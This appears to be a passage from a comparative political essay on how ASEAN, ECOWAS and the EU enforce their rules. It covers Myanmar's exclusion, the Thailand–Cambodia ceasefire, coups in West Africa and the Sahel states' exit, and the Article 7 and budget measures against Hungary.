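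This is roughly what one would expect, because the generals were fighting to stay in power, and perhaps out of prison, and a seat at a summit is worth very little by comparison. They also had support from China, India and Russia. Aid is the one area where there has been some progress. In late October 2026 ASEAN began a month-long distribution to more than 11,000 households, including some in four townships it had not reached before. It is hard to credit the summit ban for this, because the Philippine envoy's two visits to Myanmar that year could also explain it.

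#### The decision of 15 November 2026

By 2026 several ASEAN members wanted to end Myanmar's isolation. Myanmar held three-phase elections that monitors dismissed as a charade, and Min Aung Hlaing became president in April. Between July and October he visited Laos, Thailand, Vietnam, Cambodia and Malaysia.

The leaders met in Manila on 15 November and compromised. The Tribune's *ASEAN upholds non-political bar on Myanmar, offers phased return* (2026) reports that they kept the bar in place until there is "meaningful progress" on the five points, but said ASEAN "may consider the gradual restoration" of full representation if Myanmar makes sustained and concrete progress. They set no dates and no measure of progress, so restoration will depend on what the leaders can agree on at the time.

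In another clause, which may matter more, the leaders encouraged individual members to engage with all sides in Myanmar, in consultation with the ASEAN chair. Head Topics' *ASEAN Leaders May Restore Myanmar Representation on 5PC Progress* (2026), a repost of a Reuters story, describes this as an apparent endorsement of bilateral outreach. Isolation is a penalty only while the members apply it together. If five of them receive the man the summit excludes, and the summit then approves of such contacts, the penalty is mostly reduced to his exclusion from the summit.

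Thailand led the push for closer ties. Its foreign minister, Sihasak Phuangketkeow, told AFP that ASEAN needs "someone at the table who can speak on behalf of Myanmar". Joanne Lin of the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a Singapore research centre, argues in *ASEAN must hold the line on Five-Point Consensus for Myanmar's reintegration* (2026) that Myanmar's return should follow progress, not be offered in the hope of producing it. Thailand can fairly reply that five years of exclusion have not produced progress either. Lin's position makes more sense as bargaining, since ASEAN has little else to withhold. But Thailand bears more of the consequences, because it has a long border with Myanmar and has to deal with whatever crosses it. According to The Straits Times' *ASEAN seeks 'calibrated engagement' with Myanmar* (2026), analysts think that Singapore, which chairs ASEAN in 2027, opposes normal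 ties. Thailand takes over in 2028, so Myanmar's rulers have a reason to wait.

Outside pressure has also weakened, as the Trump administration has been reversing years of American isolation of Myanmar, including through secret talks. If ASEAN kept the generals out partly to please Western governments, it has less reason to do so now. ASEAN's softer line is consistent with that explanation, though Thai lobbying and the elections might have been enough to produce it on their own.

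### War between Thailand and Cambodia

Non-interference covers what governments do at home. The other central promise of the 1976 treaty, not to use force against one another, should be easier to uphold because every member has accepted it and it does not concern any member's political system.

Thailand and Cambodia have disputed parts of their 800-kilometre border for decades, especially around the Preah Vihear temple, which the International Court of Justice awarded to Cambodia in 1962. On 24 July 2025 the dispute turned into open fighting, which killed more than 30 people before a ceasefire on 28 July. Malaysia, then ASEAN's chair, brokered the talks. But VOI's *Cambodia-Thailand Agree To Involve ASEAN Observer Ensure Ceasefire Applies* (2025) cites a Reuters report that the two sides came to the table only under pressure from outside ASEAN, when President Trump told them that tariff negotiations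 with the United States would not go ahead without peace.

The July terms called for Malaysia to coordinate observers. The Thai armed forces hosted an interim team of 14 people from eight member states on a tour of three Thai provinces from 18 to 20 August, according to bne IntelliNews' *ASEAN observers monitor Thailand–Cambodia border following ceasefire pact* (2025). On 26 October the two prime ministers met in Kuala Lumpur and agreed the terms of reference for a permanent ASEAN Observer Team.

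The fighting resumed six weeks later. It lasted about three weeks, killed around 50 people and displaced more than a million, according to The Star's *Asean supports immediate ceasefire agreed by Cambodia and Thailand* (2025). The International Crisis Group, a research organisation that tracks wars, puts the death toll for both rounds at 150 or more. Cambodia accuses Thailand of using F-16 jets and heavy artillery against a village in December. ASEAN's foreign ministers held a special meeting on 22 December, where the observers briefed them and both governments stated their positions. The two defence ministers signed a new ceasefire at a border crossing on 27 December.

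#### What the observers can do

The text, which the Government of Thailand (2025) published in full, sets specific rules of conduct. Both sides must stop firing and freeze their troops in place. They may not reinforce the border, send patrols towards the other side or build fortifications beyond their own side. A joint commission is to resume surveying the boundary, and the ceasefire lines do not prejudge where it runs. The two sides are to handle incidents through liaison units along the border and direct lines between their defence ministers and military chiefs. The observer team's task is "verifying and ensuring" that both sides carry out these terms.

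The text gives the team no means to ensure anything. PA-X (2025), a database of peace agreements, lists only the observers, the liaison units and the direct lines as enforcement mechanisms. The statement warns that attacks on civilians would "tarnish the global image of the non-compliant side", but the only material consequence it attaches to compliance is the return of 18 captured Cambodian soldiers once the ceasefire has held for 72 hours. This is enforcement on a small scale, and it works because one party held something the other wanted.

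The observers' access depends on the two armies. In late June 2026 a 13-member team visited Thailand's Sisaket province, where Thai officials briefed it on Cambodian landmines and rocket fire. Observers also visited a damaged temple in Cambodia, where officials blamed Thai forces. Beltran (2026), in *Asean monitors*, reports analysts' worry that a team with no enforcement powers could lend credibility to both sides' propaganda. On the Cambodian side, a military liaison group accompanies the observers. In October the team's head, the Philippine commodore Glenn Dizon, described its mission as observing, verifying and reporting, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Reaffirms Support for ASEAN Observer Team in Monitoring Border Ceasefire* (2026).

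Reporting can still be useful, because a government that plans to claim the other side fired first has to consider what a foreign officer might write. But no agreed step follows a report. The observers do not rule on who broke the ceasefire, the High Council has never met, and the summit has penalised neither government.

#### The border in late 2026

The December ceasefire has largely held, although each side accuses the other of violations. It is unclear why it has held better than the July ceasefire. Observers were present for both, so they can't be the whole explanation. In September the Thai army examined video of Cambodian trenches and barbed wire near Hill 450 and concluded that they looked defensive, according to Thai PBS World. This calm reading of a possible breach suggests that neither army was looking for a pretext at that point.

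The underlying dispute has hardly moved. In November Cambodia's defence ministry said that 7,873 people still could not return to their homes near one border checkpoint and accused Thai troops of blocking them with wire and trenches (Mesazhi 2026, citing Anadolu). Thailand replied that its barriers were security measures on land it claims. Kao, ASEAN's secretary-general, called the ceasefire "fragile", said of the two countries' joint committees that "not much is happening", and warned against a third round of fighting. Singapore will take over the observer team in 2027.

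Cambodia has asked for a stronger mandate for the ASEAN observer team and has invited friendly countries to send their own observers. Thailand supports the team's role but prefers to settle the dispute bilaterally, as its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, repeated on 15 November, according to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV (2026). Thailand is larger and better armed, so it has less to gain from bringing in third parties. A commentary in The Phnom Penh Post (2026) argues from the Cambodian side that ASEAN's legal frameworks cannot restrain a dominant member whose domestic politics demand a show of force.

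Thailand and Cambodia also dispute about 26,000 square kilometres of the Gulf of Thailand, with gas and oil that may be worth $300 billion. After Thailand ended a 2001 agreement on the area, Cambodia began conciliation under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in June 2026, and Thailand has taken part. In late November the two sides agreed to form a joint technical group and settled some of the parameters for drawing a boundary, according to the Vietnamese site CafeF (2026). Like the High Council's, the conciliators' recommendations will not be binding. But Cambodia could start conciliation without Thailand's written consent, which the High Council requires.

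### Acharya's case and the critics

Amitav Acharya made the best-known argument that ASEAN could become a security community despite its members' political differences, first in a chapter of Adler and Barnett's 1998 volume and then in his book *Constructing a Security Community in Southeast Asia* (2001).

Deutsch expected confidence in peace to grow out of compatible values. Acharya thought that ASEAN's founders began with little in common except some norms about how to treat one another: no force, no interference, no joint military alliance, and a preference for solving the region's problems without outsiders. Their way of working, which diplomats call the "ASEAN way", is to consult quietly, avoid embarrassing one another and shelve what they cannot settle. Years of acting on these norms gave them habits of restraint and the beginnings of a common identity. Acharya described the result as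 a nascent security community, well short of a mature one.

On this account the members shared some, but not all, of the relevant values. They agreed on how states should behave towards each other and agreed not to discuss how each was ruled. This is close to Deutsch's observation that governments with clashing values can sometimes keep the clash out of politics. It also explains much about Myanmar, because a group that keeps the peace by ignoring its members' internal affairs has little practice in punishing them.

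The main evidence is that ASEAN's founding members have not fought a war with one another since 1967. Acharya also pointed to their diplomacy over Vietnam's occupation of Cambodia, which ended with a peace settlement in 1991. Even impatient commentators credit ASEAN with part of this record. In *ASEAN's regroup requires deep reforms*, the Thai political scientist Thitinan Pongsudhirak writes that it turned a war-torn region into one of peace and prosperity, but must now reinvent itself or become irrelevant.

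Critics accept that ASEAN's members have kept the peace but doubt that shared norms explain it. Collins, as noted earlier, sees only a security regime. Nicholas Khoo, in a 2004 review essay titled *Deconstructing the ASEAN Security Community*, argued that Acharya had not shown that norms, rather than interests, drove the members' behaviour. On the rival account, the five founders were all anti-communist governments that feared insurgencies at home, relied to varying degrees on American power and wanted foreign investment. War with a neighbour would have threatened their security and their investment, with or without an "ASEAN way". The history doesn't show which explanation is right, because Indonesia ended its campaign against Malaysia just as anti-communist generals were taking over in Jakarta, and the new government brought new norms and new interests at the same time.

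#### What a war between two members does to the claim

Thailand and Cambodia are not a security community. They have fought twice in a year and are fortifying the positions where the fighting stopped. *ASEAN Political Security Community* (Vohn, 2026) compares the vision in ASEAN's documents with this fighting and finds that signing them did not prevent it.

Cambodia joined only in 1999 and the founders' record is intact, as a defender of Acharya could point out. Acharya's book had also already treated enlargement as a burden on ASEAN's norms as well as a benefit. But this defence shrinks the claim from a region of eleven states to a core of five, and Thailand is one of the five. If decades of the "ASEAN way" had changed how the Thai government thinks about force, the change should have applied to Cambodia too. It seems more likely that Thailand keeps the peace with particular states for particular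 reasons.

The war also does little to support the shared-values explanation. Some ASEAN neighbours have far less in common than Thailand and Cambodia, and most of them are at peace with each other. Thailand and Cambodia differed from them in having a disputed border that matters intensely to the public in both countries. Both governments had endorsed the rule against force, but the rule failed when land and national pride were at stake.

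ASEAN's rules make it hard to explain why it penalized Myanmar but not Thailand or Cambodia. Using force against a fellow member goes against the central promise of the 1976 treaty, yet ASEAN's only standing penalty is for Myanmar's failure to carry out a peace plan within its own borders. Interests explain the difference better. Myanmar's generals were isolated, and associating with them was embarrassing. Thailand is one of ASEAN's largest economies, and the mediators would have lost the access they needed if ASEAN had punished both sides or chosen between them.

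Some of ASEAN's founding members have handled their territorial disputes better. Indonesia and Malaysia took a dispute over two islands to the International Court of Justice, which ruled for Malaysia in 2002. Malaysia and Singapore took a case over another island to the same court, which ruled for Singapore in 2008. The losing governments accepted both rulings. The islands were small, and neither loser had troops or villagers there to withdraw. ASEAN's own High Council had no part in either settlement. Cambodia turned to the same court over the land border in June 2025, and Thailand rejected the court's jurisdiction.

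## West Africa: ECOWAS, its rules against coups and the departure of three members

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) banned coups in writing in 2001 and later agreed a long list of penalties for them, whereas ASEAN's charter contains no penalty for seizing power by force. Hartmann and Striebinger (2015), in *Writing the Script*, call ECOWAS the only regional organisation that regularly threatens members with military intervention for breaking its norms. In 2017 that threat drove a defeated president out of The Gambia. In 2023 the generals who had taken power in Niger ignored it, and eighteen months later Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso left ECOWAS.

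### The rules and why dictators signed them

West African governments founded ECOWAS in 1975 to promote trade. It turned to security in the 1990s, when the great powers were losing interest in the region and a civil war in Liberia drove hundreds of thousands of refugees into neighbouring countries. Nigeria led a regional force into Liberia in 1990. After soldiers overthrew Sierra Leone's elected president, Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, in 1997, another Nigerian-led force put him back in office by March 1998, according to a 2021 compendium from Pretoria University Law Press (PULP). Both operations had a doubtful legal basis, and the UN Security Council endorsed the second only afterwards.

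In December 1999, ECOWAS leaders signed the *Protocol Relating to the Mechanism for Conflict Prevention*, which gave the next intervention a legal basis. It set up a Mediation and Security Council of nine member states that can authorise any kind of intervention by a two-thirds vote of those present. The grounds include the overthrow, or attempted overthrow, of an elected government. Unlike SADC, ECOWAS does not need the UN Security Council's authorisation and only has to inform the UN. No member has a veto on paper, but Hartmann and Striebinger write that in practice every member has sat on the council since 2001 and it decides unanimously.

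ECOWAS's *Protocol A/SP1/12/01 on Democracy and Good Governance* (2001) contains the rule against coups. Its parties accept "zero tolerance for power obtained or maintained by unconstitutional means". When a coup happens, the heads of state may refuse to back the country's candidates for international posts, refuse to hold meetings there, or suspend it from all decision-making bodies while still charging it dues. ECOWAS's *Supplementary Act A/SP.13/02/12 on Sanctions Against Member States* (2012) extended the list to fifteen penalties, adding travel bans and asset freezes for leaders and their families, an arms embargo and, as the most severe, military force. It also bars coup leaders from running for president and forbids members to recognise the governments those leaders form.

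Several leaders who signed the 2001 protocol had taken power in coups themselves, including Yahya Jammeh of The Gambia, Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso and Gnassingbé Eyadéma of Togo. Hartmann and Striebinger argue that new democracies such as Benin and Mali wanted protection from their own armies, while the autocrats wanted to look respectable to Western governments and to their opponents at home, and expected nobody to apply the rules to them. Guinea and Togo never ratified the protocol. Little is known about the negotiations, so this account is partly inference, but the motives it describes closely resemble the reasons SADC's leaders had for accepting a court.

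Nigeria's motives matter most, because it has by far the region's largest army, hosts the organisation's headquarters and pays about three-quarters of its budget. The other members could formally outvote it on the council. Hartmann and Striebinger suggest that Nigeria thought this very unlikely and that, in return, the council gave a legal basis to the kind of intervention Nigeria was already making and spread the responsibility for it.

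The rules do much less about presidents who overstay. In 2015 ECOWAS leaders considered limiting every president to two terms, but dropped the idea when The Gambia and Togo objected. Alassane Ouattara of Côte d'Ivoire won a fourth term in October 2025, and leaders at the ECOWAS summit that December only noted the election. Panapress reported that a conference in Banjul has asked ECOWAS to define "unconstitutional change" and to stop leaders from prolonging their stay in office. Coup leaders can fairly say that ECOWAS punishes soldiers for seizing power but tolerates civilian presidents who extend their time in office.

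### The Gambia, 2017

Jammeh had ruled The Gambia for 22 years when he lost the election of 1 December 2016 to Adama Barrow. He conceded, then rejected the result a week later. A delegation of West African presidents flew to Banjul and failed to persuade him to step down, so ECOWAS asked Senegal to prepare a force.

On 19 January 2017 Barrow took the presidential oath in the Gambian embassy in Dakar. The UN Security Council unanimously backed ECOWAS that day, though without expressly authorising force, and Senegalese troops crossed the border in the evening. The ECOWAS force had about 7,000 soldiers from Senegal, Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and Togo. The Gambian army was a fraction of that size, and its chief had already said his men would not fight over a political dispute. The ECOWAS troops halted to give the presidents of Guinea and Mauritania a last chance to negotiate. Jammeh flew into exile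 on 21 January without a battle.

When Yahya Jammeh left The Gambia, ECOWAS, the African Union and the UN issued a joint declaration promising to respect his security and his right to come home. ECOWAS has since narrowed that promise. Its *Final Communique* (2025), from the December summit, states that the declaration does not shield him from charges over abuses between 1994 and 2017. The leaders also warned him about the recordings he had been sending from Equatorial Guinea. Gambian victims have good reason to want him tried, but the next ruler to receive such an offer may trust it less.

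### Niger, 2023

On 26 July 2023 the presidential guard in Niger, under General Abdourahamane Tiani, detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. The army command sided with Tiani a day later. On 30 July the ECOWAS leaders, chaired by Nigeria's new president, Bola Tinubu, gave the junta one week to restore Bazoum and said they might use force if it did not. They closed the borders with Niger and stopped trade and financial transactions, and Nigeria cut off the electricity that met most of Niger's demand.

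The military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso replied that they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war on themselves. On 5 August Nigeria's Senate, whose consent the president normally needs to send troops into combat abroad, urged Tinubu to look for a political solution. The ultimatum ran out the next day. ECOWAS then ordered its standby force to prepare, and the region's defence chiefs said they had chosen a day to intervene, but ECOWAS never sent the force in.

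ECOWAS's court ordered Bazoum's release in December, but the junta ignored the order. In February 2024 ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions on humanitarian grounds, although Bazoum was still a prisoner.

### Why one threat worked

Invading Niger would have been a much larger operation than intervening in The Gambia. The Gambia had about two million people and is a strip of land along a river, surrounded by Senegal except at the coast. Niger has more than 25 million people and covers a larger area than Nigeria.

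The behaviour of the two armies probably mattered at least as much. Jammeh's soldiers declined to defend him, so the Senegalese troops did not have to fight them. Niger's army joined the coup, so an intervention force would have had to defeat it and then hold a capital where crowds were demonstrating for the junta. Barrow was also free and able to ask for help, whereas Bazoum was a hostage whom the junta reportedly threatened to kill if foreign troops came.

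Nigeria's domestic politics favoured intervention in the Gambia but not in Niger. Senegal did most of the work in the Gambia, so Nigeria could limit its support to aircraft, a warship and a small contingent. In Niger, Nigeria would have had to do most of the fighting, across a border of some 1,500 kilometres that divides Hausa-speaking families. Northern senators opposed it, the army was already busy with insurgents and bandits at home, and Tinubu had been in office for only two months after a disputed election.

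Jammeh had no foreign ally willing to help him, and the African Union had stopped recognising him. Niger's junta, by contrast, had two allied neighbours. Algeria opposed an invasion and Russia warned against one. The African Union suspended Niger without endorsing force, and the United States, which had troops and a drone base there, pressed for talks. France supported ECOWAS, but its support may have done more harm than good, because the juntas had built their popularity on hostility to France.

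The members also agreed less than they had in 2017, when none of them backed Jammeh. By August 2023 soldiers ruled four of the fifteen member states, and Cape Verde, a democracy, spoke out against using force too.

All these conditions favoured enforcement in The Gambia and worked against it in Niger, so we cannot tell which condition was decisive by comparing the two cases. Two coups within a fortnight in 2025 are more informative, because ECOWAS had the same members and rules during both.

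### Guinea-Bissau and Benin, 2025

On 26 November 2025 soldiers in Guinea-Bissau seized power three days after a presidential election and the day before the results were due. On 7 December mutineers in Benin announced on television that they had removed President Patrice Talon.

In Benin, ECOWAS members used force within hours of the coup attempt. Talon was still free, most of the army had stayed loyal, and his government asked for help. Nigerian jets attacked the mutineers that day, and the coup collapsed. Leaders at the December summit praised the Nigerian-led deployment and thanked Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana and Sierra Leone for their part, according to TV360 Nigeria's *ECOWAS Leaders Commend Nigeria-Led Troop Deployment*. Nigeria's Senate, which had resisted intervention in Niger, approved sending troops two days after the attempt. Benin held its presidential election on schedule in April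 2026.

ECOWAS did not intervene by force in Guinea-Bissau, although the country is smaller and poorer than Benin and ECOWAS already had a stabilisation mission there, so the size of the target alone does not explain when it intervenes. The military high command had taken power, and there was no obvious person to restore because the electoral commission never published the results. ECOWAS suspended the country. At the December summit the leaders rejected the junta's transition plan, demanded a short transition under an inclusive government, and said they "shall impose targeted sanctions" on anyone who obstructed it.

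The next summit was much milder. In its *Final Communique* (2026), issued in Lungi, Sierra Leone, on 19 July, ECOWAS took note of the junta's preparations for an election on 6 December, asked it to free the main opposition leader, and appointed Senegal to mediate. The communique did not mention sanctions. In October ECOWAS asked for wide consultations on the electoral calendar, as New Vision's *West Africa urges dialogue in Guinea Bissau over stalled vote* (2026) reported. By mid-November officials in Bissau were saying that they could not hold the election on 6 December, according to The Rio Times' *Guinea-Bissau Elections Explained* (2026).

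On 26 November 2026, a year after the coup, the junta's leader, Horta Inta-A, moved the election to 26 November 2028. This extended the promised one-year transition to three years, according to ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026). Xinhua's *ECOWAS urges Guinea-Bissau to reconsider political transition extension* (2026) reported that ECOWAS urged the authorities to reconsider and offered to help with the shortages of money and equipment they had given as reasons for the delay.

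In Guinea, Mamady Doumbouya overthrew the president in September 2021, and ECOWAS suspended the country and demanded elections within six months. He held a presidential election in December 2025, more than four years after the coup, and won it. Under the 2012 act he had no right to stand, and the other members had a duty not to recognise his government. At Lungi they congratulated him on his victory. In the same communiqué they urged Guinea to withdraw its troops from two enclaves along its borders with Sierra Leone and Liberia.

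On this record, ECOWAS can help a government survive a coup attempt and can remove a ruler whose army has abandoned him. It last removed a military government with a united army in 1998, in Sierra Leone, when Nigeria was also under military rule. General Sani Abacha, who had jailed the apparent winner of Nigeria's 1993 election, did not need a senate's approval to send troops to restore Sierra Leone's elected president.

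### Leaving ECOWAS and keeping the currency

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger signed a mutual defence pact in September 2023, creating the Alliance of Sahel States. On 28 January 2024 they announced that they were leaving ECOWAS immediately. ECOWAS held them to the year's notice that its treaty requires, and they ceased to be members on 29 January 2025. They said they were leaving because ECOWAS had given in to Western influence and strayed from its founders' ideals (Ejime, 2026, *ECOWAS, AES Commit to Cooperation and Mutual Respect Despite Split*).

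The three countries kept many of the benefits of membership after they left. All three still belong to the West African Economic and Monetary Union, whose eight members share the CFA franc and let one another's citizens move freely. The other five include Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire, Togo and Benin, whose ports these landlocked countries use. ECOWAS also told its remaining members to keep accepting the three countries' passports and admitting their goods duty-free until further notice. At its December 2025 summit, ECOWAS let the three stay in its development bank as "non-regional members" and admitted them to its anti-money-laundering body as non-members of ECOWAS.

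Suspended members already had less to lose by leaving. Under the 2012 act, ECOWAS halts its projects in a suspended state, but the state still owes its dues. A junta that leaves avoids the dues and any future penalty, and loses few benefits that it was still receiving.

The shared currency would have given ECOWAS more leverage over the three departing members, and ECOWAS had used it before. When soldiers took power in Mali in March 2012, ECOWAS closed the country's borders, although border closure is not among the fifteen penalties its leaders had listed six weeks earlier. Look (2012), in *ECOWAS Imposes Sanctions on Mali*, reported that the monetary union cut off the flow of cash and froze the country's assets. Within days the junta agreed to hand power to a civilian interim president. Separatist rebels had just overrun the north, so the sanctions may not have been the only reason.

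A second attempt, after another coup in Mali, went worse. ECOWAS imposed similar sanctions in January 2022, when the junta proposed to stay in power for years. The 2012 act bars court appeals against such penalties, but Mali's government appealed to the monetary union's court, a separate body, which ordered the sanctions suspended in March. ECOWAS kept them in place, as Africanews' *West African leaders soften on Mali, warn Guinea* (2022) reported, while Guinea's junta left its border with Mali open. ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions in July in exchange for a promise of civilian rule by March 2024, which the junta broke.

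#### The talks of 2026

ECOWAS's main worry since the withdrawal has been that its members will make their own arrangements with the three. In December 2024 Niger accused Nigeria of trying to destabilise it, then turned to Nigeria for fuel in 2025, as Ejime points out. At Lungi the leaders decided to negotiate only as a bloc and told members to avoid separate agreements that might threaten its cohesion. They extended the mandate of their chief negotiator, Lansana Kouyaté, to December 2026. As ECOWAS's executive secretary from 1997 to 2002, Kouyaté had helped persuade the heads of state to adopt the rules that the Sahel governments later abandoned.

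Ministers from the two sides first met formally in Dakar on 16 and 17 October 2026. They agreed to set up working groups and to aim for a framework agreement on cooperation, but did not set a date for their next meeting. The principles Ejime quotes from the communiqué are good neighbourliness, mutual respect for sovereignty, and the dignity and well-being of the region's people, none of which concerns how a government comes to power.

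ECOWAS also needs security cooperation from these talks, because jihadist groups based in the Sahel attack across the borders of the coastal states. The Lungi summit asked for a practical security arrangement with the three. ECOWAS's own alternative, a counter-terrorism brigade, is progressing slowly. ISS, an African security research institute, says the brigade is planned to have 1,650 soldiers and to be fully operational in July 2027. In July 2026 some members had still not paid the levies that fund it, and Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana and Nigeria had not agreed where to put its headquarters.

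### Did values diverge, or was leaving too cheap?

The view that enforcement depends on shared values fits this history quite well. ECOWAS wrote its coup rules when, by Hartmann and Striebinger's count, democracies had just become a majority of its members for the first time. It enforced them in The Gambia when every other member had at least a nominally elected government. As soldiers took power in one country after another, the members stopped agreeing on how rulers should gain office, and enforcement became a dispute between two camps, as one would expect from Nathan's account of SADC.

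Shared values explain some of the details poorly, though. Togo, where one family has held power since 1967, had joined Jammeh in blocking term limits in 2015, yet less than two years later it sent soldiers to help remove him. In 2023 the suspended juntas had no vote on Niger. The governments that voted agreed to threaten force, and most of them still supported the threat after the deadline passed, but they lacked a country willing to do the fighting. A change in values also can't explain why ECOWAS treated Benin and Guinea-Bissau differently eleven days apart.

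Guinea is the hardest case for the values explanation. Its military government had much in common with the three in the Sahel, yet Guinea stayed in ECOWAS. One likely reason is that Guinea has its own currency, so by leaving it would have lost the only regional market and free-movement zone it belonged to. It also had lighter sanctions to escape, since ECOWAS never closed Guinea's borders or cut off its trade, as it did with Mali and Niger.

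The ease of leaving ECOWAS explains Guinea's case better, but it cannot explain the original failure in Niger. The ultimatum to Niger lapsed in August 2023, more than five months before any of the three members announced a withdrawal. ECOWAS backed down because a war would have been long, bloody and unpopular in Nigeria, and it would probably have done so even if its treaty had contained no exit clause.

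The departures help explain ECOWAS's later conduct. It lifted the sanctions on Niger four weeks after the three states announced they were leaving, while it was trying to win them back. Since then it has congratulated Doumbouya, let its threat of sanctions against Guinea-Bissau's junta lapse, and offered the Sahel governments places in its institutions. Other motives surely played a part, including fatigue and the fight against jihadists. But leaders who have just lost three members have an obvious reason not to provoke a fourth, and Guinea-Bissau would keep the CFA franc if it left, as those three did. A government can also leave an agreement when a rule no longer serves it and the other members have little left to withhold, as Russia did with Europe's treaty on conventional forces in 2023.

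Ejime argues that the Sahel states need ECOWAS more than it needs them. If so, leaving may yet hurt them more than it has so far, though much depends on what the Dakar working groups produce. An agreement that fully restored trade and free movement but left out the coup rules would show officers across the region that a military government can have those benefits without accepting the rules.

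## The European Union and the Gulf Cooperation Council: similar states with and without a court

ECOWAS split after its members stopped agreeing on how rulers should gain office. If shared values were enough to make members follow common rules, groups of similar governments should have much less trouble. The European Union (EU), with 27 members, admits only democracies. The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), founded in 1981, consists of six monarchies (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates), and its charter mentions their "similar systems". The EU has a court that can fine governments, and the GCC has nothing comparable. Each group has had a long quarrel with a member that most of the others accused of breaking the rules, Hungary in the EU and Qatar in the GCC.

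### How the EU enforces ordinary law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces EU laws ranging from fishing rules to the AI Act. A case often starts with a complaint from a citizen or a company. The Commission writes to the government about the suspected breach and, if the reply does not satisfy it, issues a formal opinion with a deadline. Most disputes end there. If a dispute continues, the Commission can sue the government in the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, and no government can veto the lawsuit or the judgment. A government that loses has to change its conduct. If it does not, the Commission can ask the Court to impose a lump-sum fine, a daily penalty or both. The judges set the amount according to how serious the breach is, how long it has lasted and how much the country can afford.

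The EU has no officers to collect fines by force, but it pays its members large sums every year, and the Commission can subtract an unpaid fine from the next payment. National courts also apply EU law, so a government that ignores the EU's Court of Justice may lose again at home. SADC's Tribunal, by contrast, could only report a defiant government to the region's presidents.

Hungary's asylum case went through every stage of enforcement. In December 2020 the Court ruled that Hungary had unlawfully restricted access to asylum, detained applicants in transit zones and pushed migrants back across the Serbian border. Viktor Orbán's government had already closed the transit zones but kept most of the other restrictions. On 13 June 2024 the Court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of non-compliance, far more than the Commission had requested. Orbán called the ruling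 outrageous and refused to pay, so the Commission began deducting the money from Hungary's EU funds that September.

The EU therefore collected the Court's fines, but Hungary did not adopt the asylum policy the Court had ordered. If the daily penalty has run without a break, it came to about €900 million by the start of December 2026, plus the lump sum. Orbán's successor, Péter Magyar, has kept a hard line on migration and met other governments that want stricter rules, according to Daily News Hungary. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria* reported in September 2026 that about €2 billion was still blocked, partly over asylum, and that Hungary had promised to fix the problems by the end of the year. Magyar's government gets on well with the EU and has restored much of what Orbán dismantled, but it has been slow to comply on asylum. Voters' views on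 migration probably explain this delay better than any disagreement about democracy.

### Article 7 and the problem of a friendly veto

Article 7 of the EU treaty protects the union's basic values, including democracy, human rights and the rule of law. It works in stages:

1. Four-fifths of the governments can declare a clear risk of a serious breach.
2. They can then find that a serious and persistent breach exists, but only unanimously.
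3. After that finding, a large majority of them can suspend some of the member's rights, including its vote.

The accused government has no vote at any stage, so it cannot block the decision alone. However, a single ally can.

The Commission opened the first Article 7 case, against Poland, in December 2017, after its government took control of much of the judiciary. The European Parliament opened the second, against Hungary, on 12 September 2018, by 448 votes to 197, over Orbán's treatment of judges, the press and minorities. Hungary and Poland promised to veto sanctions against each other, which made the unanimous finding that sanctions require impossible. After Poland changed government in late 2023, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said he would also protect Hungary from sanctions.

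The governments could have declared a risk of a breach without unanimity, but they never voted on that either. In October 2025, seven years after the case began, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2025) was still urging them to stop delaying. By then Hungary had banned Pride marches and used facial recognition on people who joined them anyway.

The political scientist Daniel Kelemen has argued that European party politics protected Orbán. His party, Fidesz, belonged to the European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in the Parliament, until 2021. The group needed Fidesz's seats, so its leaders had a reason to tolerate what Fidesz did at home. This resembles the solidarity among southern Africa's ruling parties, although the EPP's parties all came from countries that said they valued liberal democracy. But party politics cannot be the whole explanation, since the governments still did not vote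 after Fidesz left the group.

The Article 7 case against Hungary is still open, although Orbán's party lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Magyar's Tisza party, which won 141 of 199 seats and now sits with the EPP. Closing the case requires a two-thirds majority in the Parliament, or 480 of 719 members according to Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026). The EPP wants to close it, and the far-right groups are expected to agree because they always opposed it. Socialists, liberals and Greens said in a debate on 24 November that it was too early to do so, according to tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac, no u Bruxellesu nema suglasnosti*, which expected a vote in December. Party allegiance is again shaping the outcome, although the left can fairly point out that Hungary has not repealed its 2021 law restricting what children may see about homosexuality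 and transgender people.

On 21 April 2026 the Court ruled that this same law broke EU law, and for the first time it found that a member had breached the article listing the union's basic values. According to *Hungary* (Wahl 2026), the judges limited such findings to manifest and particularly serious breaches. Even so, a majority of judges can now make a finding that the governments could not make in eight years. The Court is slow, though. In February 2026 it ruled for Klubrádió, a radio station critical of the government, five years after the station had lost its frequency.

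### Withholding money

Since 2021 the EU has also been able to withhold money from a member whose breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU budget. The Commission proposes the measure, and the governments decide by qualified majority, which means at least 55 percent of them, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Two or three governments friendly to that member therefore cannot block it. Hungary and Poland held up the EU's budget in 2020 to resist the rule. They obtained a delay while the Court reviewed it, but the Court upheld the rule in February 2022.

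The Commission proposed suspending 65 percent of the funding for three Hungarian programmes, or €7.4 billion. In December 2022 the governments reduced this to 55 percent, or about €6.3 billion, according to 444's *Visszavonták a magyar feltételességi eljárást* (2026). They also barred universities and other bodies run by public-interest trusts from EU funds. They cited corruption in public contracts and weak conflict-of-interest rules. The regulation does not apply when a government bullies its press without affecting EU money.

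The Commission blocked much more under other rules. It held back nearly all of the roughly €22 billion due to Hungary for regional development, a total that included the €6.3 billion. It also withheld €10.4 billion in grants and loans from the EU's pandemic recovery fund until Hungary met 27 conditions, mostly about judges and corruption.

Orbán's government made some concessions. It created an anti-corruption authority and in 2023 strengthened the National Judicial Council, a body of judges that oversees the courts' administration. The European Commission (2026) reports that the council still uses its new powers and in January 2026 defended judges who were under pressure.

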